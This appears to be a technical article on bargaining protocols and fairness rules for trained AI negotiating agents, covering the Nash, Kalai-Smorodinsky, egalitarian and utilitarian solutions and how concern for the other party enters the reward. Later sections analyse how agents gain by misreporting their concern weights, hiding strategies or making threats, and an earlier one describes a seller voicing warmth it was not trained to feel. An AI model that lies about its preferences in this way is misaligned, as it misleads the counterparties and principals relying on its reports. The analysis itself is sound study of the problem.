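# Bargaining and Arbitration Protocols for Trained AI Agents That Care About Others

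## What bargaining between trained agents involves

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement, but who want different agreements, settle on one. Economists have modelled it mathematically since 1950. Software agents now negotiate some prices and contracts for the person or organisation that deploys them (the principal), and many of these agents learned their behaviour through training rather than being given hand-written instructions. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models of four sizes to sell under contracts with seven to ten open terms. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters learned to bargain and earned more than twice the reward of much stronger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4.

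Tabacof and Joglekar rewarded their seller only for its own gain. A designer can also include the other party's payoff in the reward, with a positive or negative weight. This weight affects whether the agents reach an agreement and which one they reach.

### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two individuals who can collaborate to mutual benefit in more than one way. He reduced their situation to a set of feasible payoff pairs, one for each possible agreement, and singled out the disagreement point, the pair they receive if they do not cooperate.

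Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 100 points and get nothing if they fail to agree. If A gets x points and B gets y, the feasible payoffs are all pairs (x, y) with x and y at least zero and x + y at most 100. The disagreement point is (0, 0). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Giving each agent 40 points is not Pareto-optimal, since 50 each is better for both. Every division that uses all 100 points is Pareto-optimal, including 100–0. Pareto optimality therefore rules out wasting points but does not determine how to split them. Most formal fairness rules pick 50–50 here because nothing in the problem distinguishes A from B, and they select different divisions only when something does.

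Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any single party can cause disagreement by refusing. This is why the disagreement point matters. If A could earn 30 points elsewhere, the disagreement point would be (30, 0), and A would have no reason to accept any split that gave it less than 30.

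Designers of trained agents often set this number without thinking of it as a bargaining decision. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the disagreement point as each agent's fallback return, which a designer has to specify but usually leaves implicit. Tabacof and Joglekar specified it for their seller, whose reward was its own utility, scaled from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, or −0.3 if the talks ended without a deal. Even the worst contract therefore gave the seller a higher reward than walking away. In the 100-point example, an equivalent penalty would give A −30 for failure, so A would do better to accept a share of zero than to refuse it.

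The example simplifies by assuming that the agents value points in proportion to their number and that the total is fixed. Often the total is not fixed. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it to a particular use. The two agree on a revenue split before either invests, so the split affects how much each invests and therefore how much revenue there is to share. Nash idealised further, assuming highly rational bargainers of equal skill who fully know each other's preferences. Tabacof and Joglekar's seller and buyer each saw only their own preferences.

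### Protocol, strategy and rule

Discussions of automated negotiation tend to confuse the protocol, the strategy and the rule for judging the result. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, use chess to explain the difference between protocol and strategy. The protocol is like the rules for moving the pieces. It determines which deals the agents may propose and in what order. A strategy is like the way a player chooses the next move.

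In Tabacof and Joglekar's study, the buyer and seller alternated offers. The seller opened, each turn ended in a counter-offer or an acceptance, and the talks ended without a deal if the two sides had not agreed after twelve rounds. Training changed the agents' strategy considerably, but the protocol stayed the same. Before training, sellers named a concrete contract term in their opening message in 0.4% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model's size. After training at the higher of two learning rates, the largest model did so in 99.7% of negotiations and proposed about six terms at once. Its openings would have been worth 0.757 to the seller on the 0-to-1 scale if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and the final deals were worth 0.135 less. This looks like the familiar tactic of asking high and then conceding, though Tabacof and Joglekar could not establish that the openings caused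 the gain.

The rules for judging an outcome do not depend on how the agents reached it. Suppose A and B settle on a 60–40 split. Judged by the sum of the payoffs, this is as good as any outcome can be, but judged by the smaller gain, it is worse than 50–50. The measures can disagree in practice too, which is why Tabacof and Joglekar recorded the share of talks that ended in a deal and the sum of both parties' utilities alongside the seller's score. A seller that holds out for excellent contracts and loses half its customers will still have a high average utility per deal.

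Some of the confusion comes from the theory itself. A bargaining rule is a formula that assigns an outcome to every bargaining problem, and Kıbrıs notes that it can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as an arbitrator's prescription. If an arbitrator applies the formula, it becomes part of the protocol. The agents then choose strategically which payoffs to report, so an outcome that is fair by the reported payoffs may not be fair by the real ones.

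Protocols also need their own criteria, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five: efficiency, stability (no designer gains by replacing the recommended strategy with a manipulative one), simplicity, independence from a central decision maker, and symmetry between the agents' roles. These criteria can conflict. When they compared two mechanisms for agents that keep the value of their goals private, the stricter mechanism was more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

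### Equilibrium and training

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose A and B submit demands at the same time, and each gets what it asked for if the demands total 100 points or less, and nothing otherwise. Demands of 70 and 30 form an equilibrium, because either agent would get nothing by asking for more and would lose points by asking for less. Every other pair of demands that adds up to 100 is also an equilibrium.

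A policy-gradient method trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy is a neural network whose parameters determine how likely the agent is to take each action, given what it has observed. The agent plays many episodes, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make actions more likely if they were taken in episodes with higher reward than expected, and less likely if the reward was lower. Suppose agent A can demand 50 points, which agent B always accepts, or 70, which B accepts three times in five, and a refusal ends the talks with nothing for either agent. Demanding 70 earns A 42 points on average, so training pushes A toward demanding 50. But if B is also learning, training pushes it toward accepting the demand for 70, because accepting gives it 30 points and refusing gives it nothing. Once B accepts nine times in ten, demanding 70 earns A 63 points on average. B is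 part of A's environment, so the change in B's policy has made what A learned wrong.

Multi-agent researchers call this non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán explains that an agent can treat the others as part of a fixed environment when they are frozen, but not when they are learning at the same time. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided this problem by training against a frozen buyer, a language model that followed a prompt and received no reward. Their results therefore show how well one agent can learn to exploit a fixed style of buying, but little about what happens when the buyer learns too. Even when training settles down, the outcome may be poor. In Garrido-Merchán's example of a small coordination game, one equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 0.67, while each of the other two gives one player 2 and the other 1.

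### Writing concern for others into the reward

The simplest form of concern adds a multiple of the other agent's payoff to one's own. With a concern weight w, A's total utility is

U = x + w·y

where x is A's material payoff and y is B's. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, trace this form through the economics of human behaviour. A weight of 0 is selfishness and a weight of 1 is equal concern. Below 0 it is spite: A will give up points of its own if B loses enough by it.

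Inequity aversion is a concern about the gap between the payoffs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999. For two parties it is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α measures how much A minds being behind, and β how much A minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. At β = 1 an agent that is ahead would gain nothing from another point of its own, which they thought implausible in people. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the two parameters as simple models of envy and guilt.

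Here is what the formulas give when A gets 70 points and B gets 30, and both agents have the same kind of concern.

| Form of concern | A's total utility at 70–30 | B's total utility at 70–30 | Each agent's at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (w = 0) | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Caring (w = 0.5) | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| Spiteful (w = −0.5) | 55 | −5 | 25 |
| Inequity-averse (α = 1, β = 0.25) | 60 | −10 | 50 |

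A selfish B prefers 30 points to nothing. The spiteful B and the inequity-averse B both prefer no deal, because failure is worth 0 to them and this deal is worth less than 0.

The spiteful and the inequity-averse agent agree here because inequity aversion amounts to a concern weight that changes sign at equality. Rearranging the Fehr–Schmidt formula shows that an agent that is behind ranks outcomes exactly as a spiteful agent with weight −α/(1 + α) would, and an agent that is ahead ranks them as a caring agent with weight β/(1 − β) would. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, those weights are −1/2 and 1/3. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which for two agents gives weights of about −0.83 when behind and 0.05 when ahead. Such an agent is strongly spiteful when it is behind and nearly indifferent to the other's losses when it is ahead. In their games, agents could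 fine one another, and the envious agents promoted cooperation by punishing free riders. In bargaining, the closest equivalent to a fine is refusing an offer, which leaves both sides without a deal.

Under the linear form, if the total is fixed at 100, A's utility is x + w(100 − x), which rises with x for any w below 1. An agent with a concern weight of 0.5 would therefore still prefer all 100 points to any other split, although it loses less utility by conceding points than a selfish agent would. At w = 1, every full division is worth 100 to A, so the conflict disappears. By contrast, an inequity-averse agent with β above 1/2 prefers the even split.

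Notation varies between papers, so the same number or name can mean different things. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, write the weighted form as αx + (1 − α)y, so 0.5 means equal concern, which is a weight of 1 in the notation above, and no permitted value expresses spite. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) expresses the trade-off as an angle, multiplying one's own cost by its cosine and the other's cost by its sine. Between −90 and 90 degrees, the concern weight is the angle's tangent. Psychologists call this angle social value orientation. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses the same name for a target ratio between one's own and others' rewards, and bases an extra reward term on how far the actual ratio is from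 the target. Only the ratio affects that term, so it is the same whether everyone gets 10 points or everyone gets 50.

Any of these can be turned into a training objective with one substitution. A policy gradient multiplies the direction that makes an action more likely by the return that followed the action. Wei and colleagues replaced the return with the total utility and changed nothing else. For the 100-point game, the program reads the final split and credits A with x + w·y instead of x.

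The program needs the value of y, which is easy to get in a simulation but harder in a real negotiation, where the other side has reasons to hide it. Timing is also a problem when payoffs arrive step by step, because an agent that happens to receive its payoff first will briefly look unfairly ahead. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, while Wei and colleagues compared the whole stream of future rewards.

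Garrido-Merchán argues that such a substitution changes the game rather than just speeding up learning in it. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. With selfish players, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If each player is instead rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation. The designer may want that outcome, but it is a solution to a different game from the original.

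### Trained concern and apparent kindness

An agent can act generously, or talk as if it did, even when its reward includes no concern for others. In one negotiation over a car, Tabacof and Joglekar's seller told the buyer that a concession "means a lot to me", then accepted the buyer's price on condition that the deal included a service plan and accessories. One small model in the study began 53% of its turns with "I appreciate". Both models' rewards counted only the seller's own utility, apart from small penalties for badly formed or drawn-out exchanges.

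Generous offers are just as ambiguous. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, so a selfish proposer who expects low offers to fail will offer a decent share. However, Capraro and colleagues report evidence that people offer more than they think necessary, which suggests that some of the generosity is real. The dictator game provides clearer evidence because the recipient cannot refuse. In that game, more than 3,500 people who had shown they knew which choice paid them most still gave away 31% on average.

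A designer could also have a trained agent play the dictator, but the ordinary version of the game would miss moderate concern for others. An agent with w = 0.5 keeps all 100 points when it must give up one point for each point the recipient gets. To detect moderate concern, the designer has to vary how much the agent gives up. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which the dictator gave up between a quarter of a token and three tokens for each token the recipient received. An agent with w = 0.5 should give when it loses less than half a token per token received, and stop giving when it loses more.

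Kindness that comes from a prompt is a third case, and it is probably fragile. People cooperate at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it the community game or the Wall Street game, and a model trained on human writing may well react to wording similarly. Further training on the agent's own payoff can also remove a model's initial cooperative habits. A concern weight in the reward is at least an explicit number that another engineer can inspect, but it reflects what the training pushed toward, and the resulting behaviour still needs measuring.

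Anyone who builds or evaluates a bargaining system for trained agents must first decide what counts as a fair outcome, and whether the agents' concern for each other should affect that judgement. The next step is to choose a protocol, in which either the agents make the offers themselves or an arbitrator, a mediator or a contract determines the result. Once the protocol and the weight each agent gives to the others' interests are fixed, the designer can work out the equilibria, train the agents and check whether they reach one. The designer must then test the agents with partners they did not train with, and finally test for lying, exploitation and broken agreements.

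## Choosing what counts as a fair outcome

The fairness rules that agree on 50–50 in the 100-point example give different results when the agents' positions differ. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two agents each choose between two concerts, Bach (B) and Stravinsky (S). If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

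The agents can also choose between B and S at random. If they choose B with probability p, the first agent expects 2 + 2p and the second expects 2 − p. B, S and every random mix of the two are Pareto-optimal, so the agents need some further principle to choose among them.

### Four rules applied to one game

Let x and y be the two agents' material payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement payoffs.

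The utilitarian solution maximises x + y. B gives 5 in total and S gives 4, so the rule picks B.

The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the gains x − d₁ and y − d₂. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) derives it from axioms. In this game the second agent never gains more than the first, so the smaller gain is the second agent's gain, 2 − p. This is largest when p is 0, so the rule picks S.

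The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains:

(x − d₁)(y − d₂) = (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

The product is 4 at both B and S, and it peaks at 4.5 when p is one half. The rule therefore selects a fair coin flip between them, which is worth 3 to the first agent and 1.5 to the second.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Those largest gains are 4 and 2, so the rule requires (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2. This again gives p = 1/2, and each agent gets three quarters of its largest possible gain.

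The last two rules agree because the two outcomes are mirror images once the payoffs are rescaled. Dividing the first agent's payoffs by 4 and the second's by 2 gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Any rule that ignores units, treats the agents alike, never passes up an outcome that is better for both, and selects a single outcome must choose the point halfway between them.

### The axioms behind the rules

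Economists usually defend a bargaining rule by its axioms, the general conditions it meets in every problem. Nash proved that only his rule meets the following four axioms. The first is Pareto optimality. The second is symmetry, which means that agents in identical positions get identical payoffs. The third is scale invariance, which means that multiplying all of one agent's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the chosen outcome. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing an option that was not chosen does not change the outcome.

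Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three in 1975 and replaced the fourth with a monotonicity condition. If new options appear while each agent's best possible payoff stays the same, neither agent should end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose two agents can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery over them, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 75 each. If an outcome worth (100, 70) then becomes available, the Nash solution switches to it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second agent loses 5 points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises to about 76.9 each. Trained agents create new options whenever they learn a new strategy, so under the Nash solution the second agent could do better by never learning the strategy that makes (100, 70) possible, or by hiding it.

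The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the opposite weakness. Suppose the concert game also had an outcome worth (6, 0), which is no better for the second agent than refusing. The Nash solution would stay at (3, 1.5), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would shift to (3.6, 1.2), because the first agent's largest possible gain would now be 6. An agent can thus improve its share by pointing to an outcome that the other has no reason to accept.

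The egalitarian solution avoids both problems. New options never lower either agent's payoff, and unchosen options do not affect the outcome. But like the utilitarian solution, it is not scale invariant. This table shows the outcomes for the concert game and three variations of it, with all payoffs in the original units.

| Rule | Original game | Second agent's rewards × 10 | First agent's fallback raised to 1 | Outcome (6, 0) added |
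|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Egalitarian | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (2.67, 1.67) | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.25) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (3.14, 1.43) | (3.6, 1.2) |

### Why the scale of a reward matters

Only the units change in the second column of answers. With the second agent's rewards multiplied by ten, B gives the agents (4, 10) and S gives them (2, 20). The totals are now 14 and 22, so the utilitarian rule switches to S. The smaller gains are 4 and 2, so the egalitarian rule switches to B. The Nash product is ten times larger everywhere, so it peaks in the same place, and the fractions in the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula stay the same because the ten cancels.

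Multiplying a single agent's reward function by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best. Designers therefore choose a scale that keeps training updates a manageable size, and two teams working separately have no reason to pick the same one. If an arbitrator adds the two agents' rewards, or compares them to find the smaller, the result depends partly on these choices of scale. Tabacof and Joglekar's 0-to-1 scale is more principled than most, but summing the two parties' utilities on it treats a firm with millions at stake and one with hundreds at stake as having the same amount to gain.

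*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a split at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers that can't be compared between people, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Comparing two agents' rewards at least has a clear meaning if both are dollars of profit, but probably not if one is a score from a learned reward model.

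Maximising the sum of rewards can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise, even if the rewards are standardised first. Training code often divides a reward by its standard deviation, and some philosophers have proposed a similar step, equalising the variance of utilities, as a fair way to combine them. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a counterexample with two players whose utilities already have equal variance. If each follows its own interest, both get 0. The largest sum comes from an outcome that gives them −1 and 3, so the first player is worse off than without a compromise and would rationally refuse.

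Under scale invariance, multiplying an agent's reward by a constant doesn't change the outcome, but a nonlinear change to the reward can. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which a risk-neutral agent, A, bargains with a risk-averse agent, B, who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Adapted to the 100-point division, A's utility is the fraction of the points it receives and B's is the square root of its fraction, so all 100 points are worth 1 to either agent. The Nash solution gives A 66.7 points and B 33.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 61.8 and 38.2, as does the egalitarian solution, because both agents' largest gains equal 1 in this example. Maximising the sum of utilities gives B the least, with A receiving 75 points and B 25.

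The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' utilities. At 50–50, moving one point from B to A raises A's utility by about 2% and lowers B's by about 1%, so the product rises. Further transfers keep raising it until A has twice as many points as B. A policy gradient maximises average reward, so an agent trained on raw points is risk-neutral about points. If its designer compresses large rewards with a square root to steady the training, the agent becomes risk-averse, and under the Nash solution its principal gets about 17 points less than an even split against a risk-neutral opponent.

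Garrido-Merchán mistakenly says the Kalai-Smorodinsky result is milder because the rule gives up scale invariance. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) lists scale invariance among the axioms that define the rule, and the example confirms this. If B's utility is ten times the square root, the Kalai-Smorodinsky split is still 61.8–38.2, while the egalitarian split becomes roughly 99–1.

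### Setting the disagreement point

Every rule except the utilitarian one measures gains from the disagreement point, so someone has to decide what each side gets if talks fail. The simplest way is to write in a fixed value. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate prices, gives utility 0 to talks that end without a deal. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) built an agent to sell a used car. The seller could accept no less than $12,500, and the buyer could pay no more than $13,500. They set the disagreement payoff at $100 instead of zero because experiments show that people often walk away from deals that would give them very little. Since both sides had the same disagreement payoff, the egalitarian price stayed at the midpoint, $13,000. If the seller's had been $100 and the buyer's zero, the price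 would have been $13,050.

The same half-for-one relation holds when A and B divide 100 points. Under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions alike, A's share is

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

so overestimating A's fallback by 10 points gives A 5 points too many. If the errors push the two fallbacks above 100 in total, no division satisfies both agents and a deal that would have helped them disappears. In the concert game the rules differ in how far they move. When the first agent's fallback rises from 0 to 1, its Nash payoff rises by 0.5 and its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff by only 0.14. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of the Nash solution to react more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage. Small errors still have small effects, since, as Treutlein notes, the Nash solution changes continuously with the disagreement point.

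A designer can calculate the fallback, rather than assume it, by using each agent's security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the concert game, the first agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 4/3 by choosing B with probability 1/3, and the second can guarantee 2/3 by choosing B with probability 2/3. With (4/3, 2/3) as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still pick the fair coin. The egalitarian solution no longer picks S every time, and instead picks B with probability 2/9.

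The security value is pessimistic, because it assumes an opponent that will hurt itself to cause harm. A more realistic fallback is what the agents get when they play without negotiating. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) includes such a baseline, in which the players exchange no offers and each picks its commitments alone. But independent play can settle on one of the outcomes in dispute. Two agents that learned the concert game together might settle on B or S, depending on the training run. If they always choose B, their measured fallback is (4, 1). No agreement can then improve on B for one agent without hurting the other, so the Nash solution is also B.

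Treutlein also considers a threat point, where each party chooses its fallback action to strengthen its bargaining position. The Nash solution calculated from a threat point can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests. Letting agents choose their own fallbacks therefore encourages them to make threats.

When calculating the fallback or replaying the negotiation would take too much compute, the designer can estimate the fallback with a value network, a neural network that predicts how much reward an agent will collect from a given situation onward. The designer has to apply it to the situation that follows failed talks. In *TERMS-Bench*, the value of rejecting an offer before the last round includes the chance of a better one later and falls to zero only after the last round, so using the earlier value as the disagreement payoff would overstate that payoff.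 The network is also likely to be least accurate after failed talks, since agents that nearly always reach a deal produce few failures for it to learn from.

### The case for each rule

Treutlein argues for the Nash solution as a compromise between agents that cannot communicate and have to guess what the others would consider reasonable. Many different sets of axioms and several models of haggling lead to it, so agents reasoning separately are more likely to arrive at it. One of those axioms requires that if some members of a larger group have their payoffs fixed and the rest renegotiate, the rest reach the same result as before.

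Treutlein's other argument concerns agents with a common goal. Suppose two agents want the same thing and a third wants something else, and they must divide 100 points between the two goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each goal 50 points. The Nash solution maximizes the product of all three agents' gains, so the pair's gain counts twice and their goal gets 66.7 points. Treutlein considers this right because two agents want it. That seems reasonable for people, but software is easy to copy, and a principal that entered nine identical agents against one rival would get 90 points. To prevent this, an arbitrator that uses the Nash solution would have to count principals instead of agents.

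Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the coin flip. Under the standard axioms of rational choice, a lottery is worth the average of its possible results, so it can never be better than all of them. Yet the Nash product is higher for the coin (4.5) than for either concert (4), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also selects the coin. Peitler accepts that people may value a public coin flip for its own sake, or want one to break a tie or restrain a biased arbitrator, but argues that none of these reasons makes the lottery itself a better outcome. The argument depends on the premise that a group should choose as a single rational person would. Someone who thinks fairness partly means having an equal chance can reject that premise and sensibly choose the coin.

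Han and colleagues argue for Kalai-Smorodinsky using a machine learning problem in which one predictive model has to serve several groups, which are treated as the bargainers. They predicted income from age in North Dakota, where age is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. A standard method that minimises the largest absolute shortfall captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, leaving them worse off than a simple average would. Kalai-Smorodinsky, which equalises these fractions, gave both groups 57%. In 73% of the 400 cases they examined, the groups' possible improvements differed by more than about a quarter, which suggests that unequal stakes are normal. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky than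 to Nash. With three or more parties, however, no rule meets all four of the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms, so the designer has to weaken one.

The egalitarian solution appeals most where agents bargain with people over money. Shea and Yu chose it because fairness is a large part of how people negotiate. They used self-play to train a value network to predict the smaller of the two gains, made negative if the agent received less than its egalitarian share. The network then ranked offers proposed by a language model. In used-car sales, the resulting seller reached more equal deals than the comparison systems, and people rated its negotiation quality higher. The rule suits this setting unusually well because both gains are in dollars; equal gains mean very little when one side's reward is in arbitrary units.

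The utilitarian solution has the strongest argument from efficiency. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that if a compromise always respects unanimous preferences, it must maximise some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and maximising the unweighted sum can give one agent nothing, as it does when (6, 0) is added to the concert game. Peitler defends a version that first rescales each agent's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best outcome. This restores scale invariance, but the rule often produces ties. In the concert game it ranks B, S and every draw between them equally, and in the plain 100-point division it ranks 100–0 as highly as an even split.

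Han and colleagues advise choosing the axioms first, and they do not claim that one rule is best everywhere. For agents from separate companies, scale invariance is hard to give up, because nobody can check that one agent's unit of reward equals another's. That leaves Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or the rescaled sum. Kalai-Smorodinsky is safer than Nash when the agents are still learning new strategies, while Nash is safer when an agent could inflate its best possible outcome. The companies also need to choose the same rule, since agents that follow different rules may fail to agree.

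## Deciding whether concern for others enters the rule

When agents care about each other, a designer can apply a fairness rule either to their material payoffs or to their total utilities, which include that concern. Suppose two agents divide 100 points, and one cares a little about the other, who is selfish. The caring agent gets 50 points if the designer uses material payoffs, but 43, 33 or 0 with total utilities, depending on the fairness rule.

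### Concern weights in the 100-point split

Let x be the fraction of the points that A receives, so that B receives 1 − x. Let a₁ and a₂ be the concern weights of A and B, both below 1. The total utilities are

U₁ = x + a₁(1 − x)

U₂ = (1 − x) + a₂x

Both are 0 if the talks fail, so the Nash solution maximises U₁ × U₂. At the maximum the derivative of this product is zero, which means (1 − a₁)U₂ = (1 − a₂)U₁. Solving for x gives

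x = (1 − 2a₁ + a₁a₂) / (2(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂))

If the result falls below 0 or above 1, one agent gets everything.

More simply, the formula puts the Nash solution halfway between the smallest share A would accept and the largest share B would let A have. Bolle and Otto (2016) point out in *Role-dependent Social Preferences* that an agent with concern weight a would rather let the talks fail than accept a share below −a/(1 − a). If A has a weight of −0.25 and B is selfish, A refuses anything below 20 points and B would let A have all 100, so the midpoint is 60. If A's weight is 0.25, its threshold is −33.3, because A would give up 33.3 points of its own for B to receive 133.3. No split in this game allows that, but the threshold still lowers the midpoint to 33.3.

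This table shows how many points A gets from a selfish B when the rule uses total utilities.

| A's concern weight | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | any split |
| −0.25 | 60 | 60 | 55.6 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 60 | 100 |

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky column, each agent's largest possible gain is the most it can get from a split that the other would not refuse. With material payoffs, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give a 50–50 split in every row.

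The caring agent gets fewer points because the rules count its concern as a benefit it has already received. At 50–50, an A with weight 0.25 has a utility of 62.5 and B has 50. Moving one point from A to B lowers A's utility by 1.2% and raises B's by 2%, so the Nash product goes up. The egalitarian solution equalizes the two utilities at 57.1, which leaves A with 42.9 points. Under the utilitarian solution, B gets every point, because a point adds 1.25 to the sum if B gets it and only 1 if A does. The oddest result is in the top row, where the Nash solution gives nothing to an agent that would still prefer to keep all 100 points.

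A designer who uses total utilities has to apply the weights to the disagreement point as well. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points. A is selfish and could earn 30 points elsewhere, while B has no fallback and puts a weight of −0.25 on A's points. If the talks fail, A's 30 points give B a total utility of −7.5, so the Nash solution is 58–42. A designer who mistakenly entered 0 for B would get 55–45.

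### Reporting less concern than one has

An arbitrator usually has to ask for the concern weights or infer them from behaviour. In the formula, A's share rises as its reported weight falls. An agent whose true weight is below 1 always prefers a larger share, so it gains by appearing to care less, unless it already gets everything or its report makes a deal impossible.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points, and each gives the other's points a weight of 0.25 in its own utility. If both report this weight honestly, the Nash solution is a 50–50 split, and each has a total utility of 62.5. If A claims to be selfish, it gets 66.7 points, which raises its true utility to 75 and lowers B's to 50. Under the egalitarian solution, the same lie earns A only 57.1 points, but A still has an incentive to lie.

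B can also lie about its weight. An agent that reports −1 claims to lose as much from each of its partner's points as it gains from each of its own, so it accepts nothing less than half. If both report −1, they can agree only on an equal split, which according to their reports is no better for either than failing to agree. If both report weights below −1, no split is acceptable to both. More generally, two spiteful agents can agree only if the product of their weights is at most 1. For example, with weights of −2 and −0.5, the only split both accept is 66.7–33.3.

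*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies a similar lie, in which the parties misreport their utility functions. When they divide a single good, everyone knows that each wants more of it, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. Risk aversion lowers an agent's share under the Nash solution, as B's square-root utility did earlier, so each party wants to seem less risk-averse than it is. According to the summary of this result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), if the arbitrator accepts only reports that show risk aversion or neutrality, each party does best to report the least risk-averse utility allowed, whatever the other party does, and they divide the good equally.

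The same thing happens with concern weights if the arbitrator sets a floor on them. With a floor from −1 to 0, an agent with a true weight below 1 can never do better than to report the floor. Two such agents both report it and split the points 50–50. Using material payoffs would have given the same split without the two false reports.

With several goods, an agent can also lie about which ones it prefers. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) found that, under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, the equilibria when agents lie can still produce any division they would reach by trading in a competitive market with equal incomes and their true utilities. Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can also produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal.

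Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removed the restriction to risk-averse reports. A range of divisions then became possible equilibria instead of just one, and a party that could commit to its report first had an advantage. The same happens when concern weights have no floor. If A commits to a report of −3, it refuses anything under 75 points. B's best reply is to report −1/3, which makes 75–25 the only acceptable split. If B had committed first instead, B would have got the 75 points.

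Choosing a different rule won't make agents honest. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of dividing several goods among people who report how much they value each one. Maximising the product of utilities made profitable lies hard to find, because the direction of a profitable lie depended on everyone's reports. Giving each person the same fraction of the utility they would get from all the goods made the direction obvious. The first rule's advantage doesn't carry over to reports of concern weights, where even the Nash solution, which maximises the product, always rewards the same lie.

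Caring about others does not make an agent truthful either. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (Dobzinski and Oren, 2021) distinguishes an altruistic bidder, who may lie to get a better result for the group, from a moral one, who lies only if the gain is large enough compared with the others' loss. In the 100-point split, a liar gains exactly what the other side loses, so a moral agent would stay honest only if it weighed the other's loss as heavily as its own gain. An agent that gave the loss a quarter of that weight would lie. A designer who wants truthful reports has to train for truthfulness separately.

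### Choosing an agent's preferences for it

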